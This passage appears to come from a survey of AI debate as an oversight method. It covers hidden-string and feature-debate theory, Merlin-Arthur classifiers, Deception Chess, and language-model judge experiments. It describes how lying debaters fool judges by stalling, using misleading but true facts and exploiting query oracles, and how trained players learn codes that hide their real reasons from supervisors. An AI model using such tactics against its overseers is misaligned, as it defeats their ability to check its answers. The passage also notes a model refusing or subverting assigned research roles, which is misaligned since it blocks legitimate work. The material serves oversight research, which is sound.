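Limiting an adviser's strength would not solve the problem either. The 1/q limit is relative to the quantilizer's base distribution, so it offers little protection if that distribution is poor. Carey shows that the guarantee also depends on the direction of the score's errors. If the score tends to underrate good actions, either pure imitation or pure maximising offers a better guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that quantilizing beats imitation only if some fairly common actions score much better than average. In the story, the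 useful action is rare. An adviser that keeps the best 1% of all sets of four lines can reveal the decisive line at most 40% of the time, because the limit is 100 times the original 0.4%. The limit restricts rare decisive passages as much as rare misleading ones. An opponent could block a misleading passage without blocking the decisive line, provided that the judge can recognise the decisive line on seeing it.

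## Hidden strings: what a few revealed characters can prove

In hidden-string games, both debaters see the whole string, but the judge can check only a few entries. A few random patches of a picture of a coat usually tell the judge something about the whole picture, whereas a few letters from a random string may tell the judge nothing about the rest. For some questions, a judge who has read every letter but one can still only guess. Hidden strings therefore make it easy to see how much the debaters' claims can add to the evidence they reveal.

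### Counting letters by halves

As an illustration, take a hidden string of 16 letters, each an A or a B:

BAAB ABBB AABA BBAB

The hidden string contains seven As, but the liar claims eight. Under rules adapted from the prime-counting argument of Irving and colleagues, a player who gives a total must also give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to the total, so if the total is false, at least one count is false too. The honest debater points to a false count, and the liar must split that count in the same way.

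| Letters in dispute | Liar's count | True count | Liar's counts for the halves | Half the honest debater picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 | 1–8 |
| 1–8 | 4 | 3 | 2 and 2 | 5–8 |
| 5–8 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 7–8 |
| 7–8 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 8 |

After four halvings, the liar is claiming that letter 8 is an A. The judge looks at it, finds a B and rules against the liar. If the honest debater gives the counts instead, all of them are true, so any letter the liar steers the game towards will match the honest debater's claim.

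The challenger has to know the string. If the liar puts only one false count in each split, a challenger who picks halves at random reaches the false letter in one game in 16.

The letter proves very little by itself. Suppose the judge ignored the claims and thought that every unseen letter was equally likely to be an A or a B. After seeing one B, this judge would consider totals of seven and eight equally likely. The B disproves the total of eight only because the liar's counts required an A in that position. The claim that the total is seven would still have to be tested by the same questioning.

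The judge must also rule against any player who refuses to split their total or whose final claim fails the check, whatever the judge thinks of the totals. If the judge instead voted for the more plausible total, the liar would keep repeating "eight" and refuse to split it, since every extra count gives the opponent something to attack.

### Revealing letters without making claims

Now suppose that the players can only reveal letters, three each, as they reveal pixels in the digit game. The liar, who wants a higher count, reveals three As, and the honest debater reveals three Bs. The judge expects half of the ten unseen letters to be As, which makes eight in all. The liar's total has a probability of about 25% and the true total about 21%, so the honest debater loses despite making no mistake.

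Parity, meaning whether the number of As is odd or even, is harder still. In a random string, each unseen letter is as likely to change the answer as to leave it the same, so the judge stays at 50% until it has seen all 16 letters.

When debaters can make claims about parts of the string, parity is no harder than counting. A liar who says that the number of As is even must say whether each half contains an odd or an even number, and exactly one of those two statements will be false. As with counting, halving the string four times narrows the dispute to a single letter.

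In the method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge inspects a single disputed step, which avoids the repeated halving. One debater writes down after each letter whether the number of As so far is odd or even, and the opponent names a step where this record goes wrong. Naming one of 16 steps takes four bits. The judge reads those four bits, the entry at that step, the entry before it and the letter, for a total of seven bits. For a string of a million letters, the total is 23 bits.

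They also prove that the judge can't get by with much less. If two strings differ only in letter 8, so that one has an odd number of As and the other an even number, a single debate transcript can fit both. One player is honest if the first string is the real one, and the other is honest if the second is. A judge who never looks at letter 8 will give the same verdict in both cases and be wrong in one.

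The same is true of every other letter, so for each letter, some debate must be able to lead the judge to check it. A judge who reads q bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can check fewer than 2^q places across all possible debates. For parity, q must therefore be at least the base-2 logarithm of the string's length, which is four for 16 letters and 20 for a million. A judge who chooses at random what to check, and may be wrong a third of the time, can lower this minimum by at most about three bits.

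In practice, a person's time is likely to be the scarce resource. So Li and colleagues model human judgement as a function that returns yes or no for any question, and they look for debates that need it only a few times.

These games appear to have been studied only in theory so far. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether debates between real language models can work with so few checks. The closest published experiments use hidden stories and invented worlds, where the evidence is in ordinary language.

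### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey turned the game without claims into a general model called feature debate. It covers the digit game, where the features are pixels, as well as strings, where they are letters. A debate goes as follows:

1. Chance picks a world, which is an endless list of features w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each a number from 0 to 1. The judge knows how probable each world is but not which one chance has picked.
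2. The question asks for the value of some function f of the features, also a number from 0 to 1. Both debaters see the whole world and name their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time.
3. The debaters take turns revealing one feature each for N rounds, so the judge sees 2N features. Chance decides who starts.
4. The judge works out f̂, the average value of f over all the worlds that fit the revealed features, giving more weight to more probable worlds.
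5. The first debater receives u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and the second receives −u₁.

A debater therefore gains when the judge's final belief is closer to its own answer than to the opponent's. If the answers are 0.7 and 0.2 and the judge's final belief is 0.6, the first debater gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

Debaters in this model never lie about a feature. The judge can check one feature per debate, so an opponent could expose any lie. Like the 2018 digit judge, this judge does not consider why debaters chose the features they did.

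Once both debaters have answered, the one with the higher answer always tries to push the judge's belief up, and the other tries to push it down. The result may depend on who moves last. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers are exactly those between the two possible results, inclusive. Debate is trustworthy on a question only if both results are close to the truth.

This suggests that if changing who goes first changes the outcome a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The 2018 digit results fit this pattern. Without precommitment, moving second mattered far more and the honest debater won less often. But the judge can still be wrong when the order makes little difference. In the counting game with three letters each, the judge expects eight As whoever starts, and the true number is seven.

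### Where truth wins and where it loses

The main positive result is that the honest debater wins whenever the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds. Suppose the question is whether letters 1 and 5 of the string match. With two rounds, the honest debater can reveal both letters, whatever the opponent does. The guarantee is modest because the honest debater wins by showing the judge everything relevant.

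The guarantee fails if the answer depends on even one feature too many. In a parity question about N + 1 random letters, either debater can keep the judge at 50% by revealing only irrelevant features. The best answer for both debaters is then 0.5, although the true answer is always 0 or 1.

Other questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a debate has six rounds and the question is whether all 16 letters are As, which they are. The honest debater reveals six As, while the liar uses its turns on irrelevant features. Ten letters are still hidden, so the judge puts the chance of a yes at one in 1,024.

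With 15 rounds the judge would still be at only 50%. The result is worse if the features can take any value from 0 to 1 and the question is whether 16 of them all equal exactly 1. The judge considers an exact 1 so improbable that its belief stays at zero until it has seen the last one. Until then, the liar's answer of 0 wins, with the largest possible error.

A rule that allowed claims would reverse the advantage. The honest debater would say that every letter is an A, the liar would have to name an exception, and the judge would check that one letter. Kovařík and Carey think that high-level claims are critical to the success of debate, but leave them for later work. They imagine a dispute over whether a hidden photograph shows a dog or a cat. One debater says that a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a collar on a white cat. The debaters continue until one of them makes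 a claim about a single pixel, which the judge can check.

On some questions, each revealed letter changes the judge's answer. Suppose each letter has only a 1% chance of being an A, but this string happens to be all As. The question is again whether the number of As is odd or even. After the first letter, the judge is 87% sure that the number is odd, because it expects no more As. After the second, it is 88% sure that the number is even. The judge stays confident but switches its answer with each new A, so whoever speaks last wins.

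A liar can also stall. Kovařík and Carey add an improbable problem to a question, along with an equally improbable fix. The judge ignores both until the liar reveals the problem. Its belief in the honest debater's answer then drops to zero unless the honest debater uses a turn to reveal the fix. In the holiday debate, the problem is the late passport and the fix is the expedited service. If the honest debater has six turns and needs four to make its case, three such objections defeat it. Some objections are even more effective because each takes several turns to answer.

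### Independent evidence

Debate behaves much better when each feature is a separate piece of evidence, as with a list of pros and cons. Kovařík and Carey consider a yes-or-no fact that nobody can observe directly. Once the fact is fixed, no feature says anything about any other. The strength of a feature is

ev = log [P(feature if yes) / P(feature if no)]

and the judge adds up the strengths of everything it has seen:

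log-odds of yes = starting log-odds + ev₁ + ev₂ + …

With logarithms to base 2, each extra point doubles the odds of yes. There is exactly one best answer, and each debater reveals its strongest remaining evidence. It doesn't matter who goes first, because addition gives the same total in any order.

But that answer can still be wrong. In an invented case, the odds start out even, the evidence for yes has strengths 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the evidence for no has strengths 2 and 2.

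| Rounds | Total for yes | Total for no | Judge's probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 89% |

The right answer is 89%, because a judge with all the evidence would believe that. The judge is further from it after two rounds than after one. A short debate favours a side with a few strong points over a side with many weaker ones, and the error depends on how much evidence each side has left when the debate ends.

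A judge can limit that error. If a player always uses its strongest evidence first, its remaining evidence can't be stronger than what it has just shown. The judge can therefore stop once the losing side can no longer catch up. If the judge also knows the number of relevant features, it can work out how far the hidden ones might still move its belief.

### One bit at a time

In another version of the game, a debater can reveal only one binary digit of a feature at a time, starting with the first after the point. If the feature is 0.75, which is 0.11 in binary, the first digit shows only that the feature is at least one half. This limit is meant to represent a judge who can take in only a little information at once.

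Such a debate can still get close to the truth if later features matter less and less. Let L be the most that the answer can vary between worlds, and suppose that feature 1 accounts for at most half of L, feature 2 for at most a quarter, and so on. The honest debater reveals a digit of feature 1, then a digit each of features 1 and 2, then of features 1, 2 and 3. After 1 + 2 + … + n rounds, the judge's error is at most

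L · (n + 2) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

This is 19% of L after ten rounds and 0.6% after 55. Kovařík and Carey simplify the bound to L divided by 2 to the power √N, with √N rounded down, but this is too optimistic for very short debates. After one round, the simplified bound limits the error to half of L, while their argument supports a limit of only three quarters of L.

The condition rules out parity, where the last letter matters as much as the first. So without claims, short debates work when no single hidden feature can change the answer much. Requiring players to split their claims would remove that restriction.

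### A code made of useless features

In all these games, the judge takes a revealed feature at face value. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) shows that a judge can also learn from the choice of feature. The goal is an image classifier that points to the part of the picture that justifies its decision. The judge, Arthur, sees a feature chosen either by Merlin, who wants the right classification, or by Morgana, who wants a wrong one. Arthur doesn't know who chose the feature and may answer "don't know".

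Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could cheat by agreeing on a code. Suppose that sea and sky are equally common in pictures of boats and pictures of islands. Merlin could show sea for every boat and sky for every island, and Arthur would always be right, although neither feature is evidence of the class. Morgana can exploit this code by showing Arthur the sky in a picture of a boat, which he would then classify as an island.

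The code can still work if Arthur sees both players' features together, as in a debate. Wäldchen and colleagues prove this with lists of two numbers. One class contains [1, 2], [3, 4], [5, 6] and so on, and the other contains [3, 2], [5, 4], [7, 6] and so on. Apart from the values at the two ends, every number appears once in each class, so seeing one of them gives no information about the class.

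Suppose the hidden list is [3, 4]. Merlin always reveals the smaller number, here the 3 in first place. Arthur always picks the list with the largest sum among those that fit what it has seen. The 3 fits both [3, 4] and [3, 2], and Arthur correctly picks [3, 4] because its sum is larger. Morgana can't prevent this, even if Arthur doesn't know which player is Merlin. If Morgana reveals nothing or repeats the 3, Arthur's choice is the same, and if it reveals the 4, only [3, 4] fits.

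If Arthur had to assess each number separately, even with the best strategy Merlin would fail to convince Arthur up to a third of the time, and Morgana would fool it up to a third of the time.

Trained networks can find such codes on their own. In an experiment on census records, Wäldchen and colleagues trained Arthur to accept only men's records and let Merlin reveal one of 12 entries. When they penalised Merlin for revealing a person's sex and did not train Arthur to resist Morgana, Merlin began to reveal education for men and working hours for women. When they did train Arthur to resist Morgana, Merlin went back to revealing sex despite the penalty. With a larger penalty, Merlin stopped revealing sex again, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance.

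A supervisor who only wants correct answers might not mind a code like this. But one who wants to know the reasons would learn nothing useful from the evidence shown, even if the verdicts were always right. The risk is greatest with a trained judge, which has many chances to learn what a player's choices mean, as some judges in the 2026 image game may have done. A frozen judge trained on random evidence cannot learn a code.

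### Choosing the rule that picks the winner

The judge in feature debate just reports what it believes. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) ask how much better a judge could do by announcing a rule in advance and sticking to it, even if it has little to do with the merits of the evidence.

In their main example, a politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. The politician knows that 32 of the 40 past rises support one side and eight the other, but not which side has the 32. Two economists who know every case argue opposite sides, and the politician has time to check four examples from each. All eight will be genuine, so they seem to prove nothing. A judge who sees four As and four Bs from a hidden string of 40 letters has the same problem.

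The solution is to test how much choice each economist has. The side with 32 examples can form 35,960 different sets of four, while the side with eight can form only 70. Suppose the politician ranks all these sets at random, publishes the ranking, and lets the higher-ranked submission win. Each economist will submit their highest-ranked set, and the side with more sets will almost always win. By the formula that Heckett and Conitzer prove, the wrong side wins with probability 70 / (70 + 35,960), or about 0.2%.

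The politician can do better still if each economist knows what the other could submit. The improved rule has three parts:

- The politician highlights about 0.45% of all possible submissions at random.
- A highlighted submission beats one that isn't highlighted.
- For every pair of highlighted submissions, the politician decides the winner in advance by tossing a coin.

The stronger side has about 162 highlighted sets on average, while the weaker side usually has none. Even if the weaker side has one or two, the stronger side can almost certainly find a set that beats them. The error is at most 0.0035%.

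This works only if the economists know each other's options. If they don't, there are cases where no rule can get the error below n/(2m), where m is the number of submissions the right side can make and n is the number the wrong side can make. The random ranking has an error of n/(m + n), which is less than twice that limit.

The random ranking is also much less useful when the two sides are close. In the 16-letter string with seven As and nine Bs, suppose the question is which letter is more common and each player reveals three letters. The player arguing for A has 35 possible sets and the player arguing for B has 84, so the ranking would pick the wrong side 29% of the time.

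A random ranking can also fail badly if the honest side has fewer arguments. Suppose the question is whether all 16 letters are As, and exactly one is a B. If each player reveals one letter, the liar has 15 to choose from and the honest debater has one, so a random ranking would favour the liar in 15 games out of 16. A judge who always ruled that a revealed B wins would never be wrong.

The best rule therefore depends on the question, and may be hard to find. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has a perfect rule is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP and nobody knows a fast method that always works. In their full-size example, the politician recognises 200 historical periods and any four might make up a submission, so a complete rule would be a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns.

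## Games where the arguers may lie in words and the judge can check a little

In the 2018 digit game, a debater could mislead the judge only by choosing which true pixels to reveal. People who argue in words can also lie, so Irving and colleagues designed a second game in which the judge hears any number of claims about a hidden photograph but can be certain of only two pixels.

### A cat, a dog and two pixels

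The game is played by two debaters and a judge, all of them people. The debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge doesn't. One debater argues that it is a cat and the other that it is a dog. Irving and colleagues recommend assigning the sides at random, because debaters who chose their own sides might both tell the truth.

The debaters can say whatever they like. They can also draw rectangles on the photograph. The judge sees these rectangles on a blank background, so a debater can point to a place without showing what is there. Each debater may reveal one pixel per debate, and the website that Irving and colleagues built for the game guarantees that this pixel is genuine.

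In their example, Alice is honest and says that the photograph shows a cat. Bob says that it shows a dog. Alice draws a small, thin rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't agree that it is an eye without helping her case, and he can't safely deny that it is green, because she could reveal the pixel. So he accepts the colour but says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass.

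A pixel from the centre would not help Alice now, because both stories predict green there. She needs a place where the stories differ, so she replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob can claim that there is, which Alice can disprove by revealing a pixel, or he can invent a reason why the blade stops short, which gives Alice another story to test. They continue until they disagree about one particular pixel and Bob has run out of plausible explanations. Alice reveals that pixel and wins.

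Irving and colleagues argue that limiting each player to revealing one pixel hardly matters, because Alice can use a pixel without revealing it by stating its colour. If she is lying, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge can conclude that he knows her statement is true. Bob can challenge any pixel she mentions in this way, so she could describe hundreds of them, as long as the judge has the time and can follow.

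The threat lasts only while Bob still has his pixel. If an honest player uses it early, on something that doesn't settle the debate, a lying opponent is then free to say anything about colours. The judge also has to treat a single exposed lie as decisive, because otherwise a liar could be caught once and still win.

Checking a pixel can't settle a dispute about what the colours mean, either. One early player, who came away more optimistic about debate, found it almost impossible to prove that a picture showed whiskers. Whiskers are good evidence of a cat, but a pale pixel could be part of one or just light on fur. If the cat was black, a liar could claim that a patch of its chest was a dog's nose, since both would be dark. The same player once argued that an animal was a cat because it had a tortoiseshell coat, which the player knew dogs don't have. A judge who didn't know this couldn't check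 it, and a liar could have invented a similar rule.

The evidence that the honest player wins this game is informal. Irving and colleagues played it at OpenAI and reported that the honest player usually won, and that lying was "extremely difficult" against people who knew how to play. They didn't publish a win rate or the number of games, and they left formal tests for later. They also usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to make the game fairer to the liar. Inventing details that fit together takes longer than looking at a photograph, so some of the honest player's advantage may come from how slowly people make up consistent lies. An AI system that could generate a convincing picture of a dog and describe it might not have this difficulty.

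Irving and colleagues also proposed a version with a hidden Wikipedia page, where each debater could reveal one word. The same threat should work there. A debater could recite a whole sentence from the page, and an opponent who revealed nothing would be admitting that the quotation was accurate. Later experiments with hidden stories instead let debaters show the judge verified quotations.

In either version, the honest player has to get the liar to commit to a statement that a pixel or a word can disprove. This was hard in debates about physics puzzles that OpenAI ran in late 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that liars ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or answered with questions of their own. In a debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The liar stalled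 by asking what that meant, and added a new question to take control of the debate. Other liars made statements that were each true but broke the problem down in the wrong way. The debates did not work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions several copies of the opponent that can't communicate with each other. If the opponent is lying and has kept a claim vague, the copies will tend to give inconsistent answers, which the honest debater can quote to the judge.

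### Deception Chess

A weak chess player sees the same board as a strong adviser but is worse at judging moves. This is a skill gap, unlike the information gap in the cat-or-dog game. In 2023, a member of the forum LessWrong who goes by Zane used chess to test whether people can tell good advice from bad when they can't fully evaluate either. Under the rules in LordWilmgaddark's *Deception chess*, an inexperienced player faces a medium-strength chess program and takes advice from three stronger players, two of whom are secretly trying to make the player lose. The player represents an AI researcher getting help from an AI system that may be malicious.

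Zane organised only two games. The player won the first, but at the end he thought one of the liars was 70% likely to be the honest adviser. The liars had mostly suggested good moves in the first half of the game to gain his trust. One of them had talked him out of a mistake that the honest adviser was recommending.

In the second game, a near-beginner lost, although he said afterwards that he had been sure one of the advisers was lying. Short of time, he followed that adviser's suggestion to capture a rook, even though the honest adviser called the move a horrible blunder. He lost his queen on the next move. The advisers could explain very little to him beyond the next move or two, so they argued about general strategy, where a bad plan is easy to defend.

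The result of a game is a poor measure of how well the player judged the advice, since the player who won had trusted the wrong adviser and the player who lost had correctly identified a liar. In *AI debate*, Richard Willis (2023) tested the judging more directly by writing the parts of two AI advisers himself and letting readers question them about a chess position. The honest adviser recommended moving a pawn one square, which gives White a large advantage. The liar recommended moving the same pawn two squares, which gives Black a large advantage.

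One reader questioned both advisers in detail and bluffed that neither could be trusted, to see how they would respond. The reader then chose the liar's move with 75% confidence. Most of the reader's questions about that move were about a reply that White could handle. The reader never asked the honest adviser about the capture that refutes the move, and because the advisers could only answer questions, the honest one could not bring it up.

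### Three invented worlds

In 2026, a collaborator of the machine-learning practitioner Jack Maiorino ran a similar test with language models and counted how many facts the judge could check. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, covering their governments, histories and unresolved problems. No judge could know anything about them in advance. The experimenter then generated 106 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Answering them required combining several facts.

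One question is whether a blockade strengthened or weakened a country's economy relative to its rival's. The correct answer is that the blockade strengthened the economy, because the country learned to smelt iron while the rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The liar argues that the country lost its supply of tin and had to adopt an inferior metal at great cost.

Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, could read the description, and each argued for one of the two answers over three rounds. The judge was either the same model or one with 8 billion parameters, and it saw only the arguments. It could also ask a fixed number of questions of an oracle, another copy of the large model that could read the description. Each question had to be whether the text supported a claim from the debate, and the oracle had to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

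Each question produced three debates, so the figures below come from 318 verdicts each, except for the 39 verdicts with 20 queries.

| Queries allowed | Liar's win rate, large judge | Liar's win rate, small judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

With no queries, the large judge picked the right answer 98.1% of the time. Giving it two queries raised its mistakes from 6 to 30. With 20 queries, it got all 39 verdicts right, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a judge with a 5.3% error rate would have about a 12% chance of doing the same.

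To find out why the queries made the judges less accurate, the experimenter read debates that a judge had got right without queries and wrong with them. In about 60% of the large judge's cases, it had asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle had rejected it. In about 80% of the small judge's cases, it had asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the liar, received a "yes" and concluded that the liar had the better case.

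### Bugs, placebos and a shrinking effect

An audit of the program in July 2026 undermined this explanation. Maiorino reports in *Testing failure modes of debate-style AI control schemes* that the program had recorded every "not addressed" as a "no" and garbled nearly every query. He withdrew the conclusions about why the judges went wrong.

One of the original examples shows how the first bug could have hurt an honest debater. A judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the government had paid and didn't mention a dispute, so the right reply was "not addressed". The judge received a "no" instead, which made a mostly accurate claim look like a lie.

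Maiorino then repeated the comparison several times, with these increases in judges' errors relative to having no queries:

| Test | Queries | Increase in errors, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debates, with the bugs | A few | 7.2 | 4.6 to 10.2 |
| Original debates, bugs fixed | A few | 3.4 | 1.3 to 5.9 |
| New debates, four judges | 2 | 3.9 | 2.2 to 5.7 |
| The same new debates, two judges | 1 | 3.8 | 1.8 to 5.8 |
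| New worlds, seven judges | 1 | 0.77 | 0.43 to 1.10 |

The bugs explain roughly half of the original effect. To investigate the rest, Maiorino gave some judges placebo turns, which extended the conversation without adding information, and errors rose by 1.6 points. He also gave a judge the queries and replies from earlier sessions as a neutral table in a fresh conversation, which removed a large share of the harm. The facts were the same, so some of the harm must come from how the judge receives them. The judge may infer too much from a reply because it chose the question, or the extra turns may distract it from the arguments.

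The new debates also fixed a flaw in the original ones, where each debater knew the opponent's case in advance. In the new debates, Maiorino meant every judge to see each debate twice, with the two answers in swapped positions, but the program never swapped them. Giving both positions equal weight afterwards put the increase at 4.56 points.

That average combines two very different results. In a comment on the project's page at Manifund, a website that distributes grants, Satoshi Kawasaki noted that errors rose by 1.4 points when the correct answer was in one position and by 7.7 when it was in the other. The two figures come from different debates, so position may not explain the whole difference. Kawasaki calculated that if swapping the answers would have changed the effect by the same amount in every debate, the overall increase would still be at least 2 points.

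The last test was the largest, with 1,070 questions and seven judges, most of them recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In a trial run, judges without queries were wrong on fewer than 10% of the questions, which triggered a stopping rule Maiorino had set in advance. Harder questions didn't help, because the remaining mistakes came from ambiguous questions. He and his collaborator disclosed the change and went ahead anyway with an uneven match, in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 argued the honest side against Claude Fable 5.1.

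Judges made mistakes on 4.34% of the questions with no queries, 5.11% with one and 4.29% with six. The increase with two queries was too small to distinguish from chance. Six of the seven judges did worse with one query, but even that result is fragile. A filter was supposed to stop judges from asking the oracle for the answer, but about one in ten of the queries it let through broke or may have broken this rule. If such queries had changed the verdict in one session out of 400, the effect would disappear.

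Maiorino concludes that a few checks can hurt a judge, but that the harm is small for strong judges and mostly affected weaker ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's results support this, since it was wrong 21% of the time without queries and made about 70% of all the mistakes in that condition. An earlier result from the new debates fits less well, because one query raised the error rate of Qwen3.8, by far the larger of the two judges, by 5.3 points. Llama 3.3 70B's error rate rose by 2.3 points, which could have been chance. The last test also changed the worlds, the debaters and the oracle, so stronger judges may not be the only reason the effect shrank.

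The judges in that test did best when they had the full description of the world and no debate, getting 0.59% of the questions wrong. When they had both the description and the debate, they got 2.41% wrong. Persuasive arguments can evidently mislead even a judge who can check everything.

### When a few checks help

Extra information can't make a perfectly rational judge worse on average, because such a judge weighs each reply correctly and ignores any that are uninformative. The judges in the invented worlds must therefore have misread some replies or lost track of the arguments.

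A judge can easily read too much into a "yes" from the oracle. Suppose each debater makes ten factual statements, and only one of the twenty, made by the liar, is false. The judge has no other evidence and asks an accurate oracle about one statement at random. There is a 5% chance that this is the false one. Otherwise the oracle confirms the statement, which should raise the judge's confidence in the debater who made it from 50% to only about 53%, because nine of the liar's ten statements would also have passed. A judge who always sided with a debater whose statement passed, and against one whose statement failed, would be right 55% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the small judge using the arguments alone.

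If the honest debater chooses which statement the oracle checks, the oracle exposes the lie every time. In the cat-or-dog game, the debaters choose which pixels to reveal, and they know exactly where an opponent has lied. In the invented worlds, the judge chooses the queries but knows less than anyone else in the game. Willis's reader was in the same position and asked about the wrong reply. The proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that a judge can decide a debate by reading very few bits also depends on an opponent who points to the faulty step.

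To test why the queries increase errors, the same debates could go to three groups of judges. The judge would choose the query in the first group, the honest debater would choose it in the second, and it would be picked at random in the third. If poor choices are the main problem, judges should make fewer errors with the honest debater's queries than with no queries. If they still make more, the more likely cause is the interruption or how judges read the replies. A full version of the test would let both debaters choose, since a real supervisor doesn't know which one is honest.

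The original plan for Maiorino's project also included stronger liars, who would draft several arguments and use the most convincing one. This matters because a liar who knows that someone will check the facts can avoid false statements altogether. In the debate about the blockade, the liar accepted that iron output had overtaken the old bronze output but called the figure misleading because it ignored the cost of switching. The oracle could have confirmed every number in that debate without settling whether the country had gained overall.

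## Stories, mathematics and code: the same questions put to language models

Harder tasks can support or contradict several results from the image games. With a frozen judge, an adviser's answers got worse as the adviser grew stronger, while debate held roughly steady. With a trained judge, adding an opponent gave no clear benefit. Extra turns added little, and the judge's verdicts sometimes got worse while the debaters' answers got better. Researchers have also run such games with language models on stories, mathematics, logic and code, nearly always with a frozen judge.

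### Stories the judge cannot read

The clearest early success came in a test where the debaters had information the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story. The debaters could quote from it, and a program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text. In consultancy, a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

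| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap. In consultancy, the model judge scored little more than the 50% it would have got by always believing the consultant.

To make the players stronger, Khan and colleagues had a model write several versions of each argument, 16 in the main experiment, and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Judge accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants became more persuasive. Accuracy followed a similar pattern with the frozen judge in the image game, but there the adviser chose its own answer and lied more often as it grew stronger. The consultants in Khan's study could not choose which answer to defend, so their result shows only that selecting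 for persuasion helped false arguments more than true ones.

Stronger debaters made debate work better on stories but made little difference on images. This may be because good quotations are hard to choose. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually with badly chosen quotations. A stronger debater should choose better ones. In the image game, even the weakest setting averaged the judge's scores over every possible set of patches, which left less room for improvement.

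Human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who read a finished transcript. This fits the experiments with invented worlds, where choosing their own queries often made judges do worse.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained the debaters on hidden stories instead of only filtering their arguments. Judge accuracy again rose with the debaters' skill. Training the consultants brought no such improvement.

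All of this depends on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a liar could make up a different story in which the false answer is true.

### When the judge can see everything

Hiding a story from the judge mainly tests an information gap. To test a skill gap as well, Kenton and colleagues added mathematics, coding, logic and questions that combine text with images, and made the judge a weaker model. Debate still beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters chose which answer the consultant argued for. Debate clearly beat an unaided judge only on tasks where the judge lacked the text, and results on the other tasks were mixed. Much of the benefit on stories therefore probably came from closing the information gap.

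A group at New York University tried to create a much wider skill gap. In *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, people who had never programmed had to say which of two outputs a piece of Python code would produce. They could see the code and use a search engine, and language models argued for the answers. In one question, the code looks like a routine for writing 8 in base 3, but it subtracts 3 at each step instead of dividing by 3, so it returns 222 rather than 22.

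The group ran two pilots, each with 10 debates and 10 consultancies. Judges were right in 80% of the debates in both pilots, and in 100% of the consultancies in the first pilot and 90% in the second. Across both pilots, they were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies. Even if every verdict were independent, two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about a third of the time.

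The bigger problem was that the dishonest debaters argued very badly. One had to defend the claim that "Hello world" contained a sentence starting with the word "I" and resorted to an abstract reading of the code. Another conceded that its own answer was implausible. The group then switched to Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if the prompt hinted at deception and sometimes argued for the correct answer instead. It was more willing to defend false answers to harder questions, but the honest debater also made more mistakes on those questions.

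The group dropped the project but did not count it against debate. A liar with no opponent should have been able to fool a non-programmer, but this almost never happened, so there was little for an opponent to prevent. The image game avoids this problem because a computer can search for the most convincing lie, so nobody has to get a well-behaved model to lie.

### The agent score difference

A consultancy score as high as 19 out of 20 still depends on how today's models happen to behave. To try to remove this dependence, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed measuring how much a protocol rewards a player for telling the truth.

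Each question needs two runs. In one, the player argues for the true answer, and p_T is the probability that the judge ends up giving that answer. In the other, the player argues for the false answer, and p_F is the judge's probability for the false one. The agent score difference is

ASD = log p_T − log p_F

Suppose a judge in consultancy ends up with p_T = 0.8 and p_F = 0.6. With natural logarithms, the difference is −0.22 − (−0.51), or about 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations, and here they show that the judge tends to believe the consultant. Such a judge is right half of the time if the experimenter assigns the answers at random, and always right if the consultant picks its own answer and happens to be honest. The score difference is 0.29 in both cases because the consultant's incentive is the same.

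When identical debaters speak simultaneously, both runs produce the same transcript, so p_F = 1 − p_T. A judge who gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 must give the false one 0.2, and the difference in log probability is log 0.8 − log 0.2, or 1.39.

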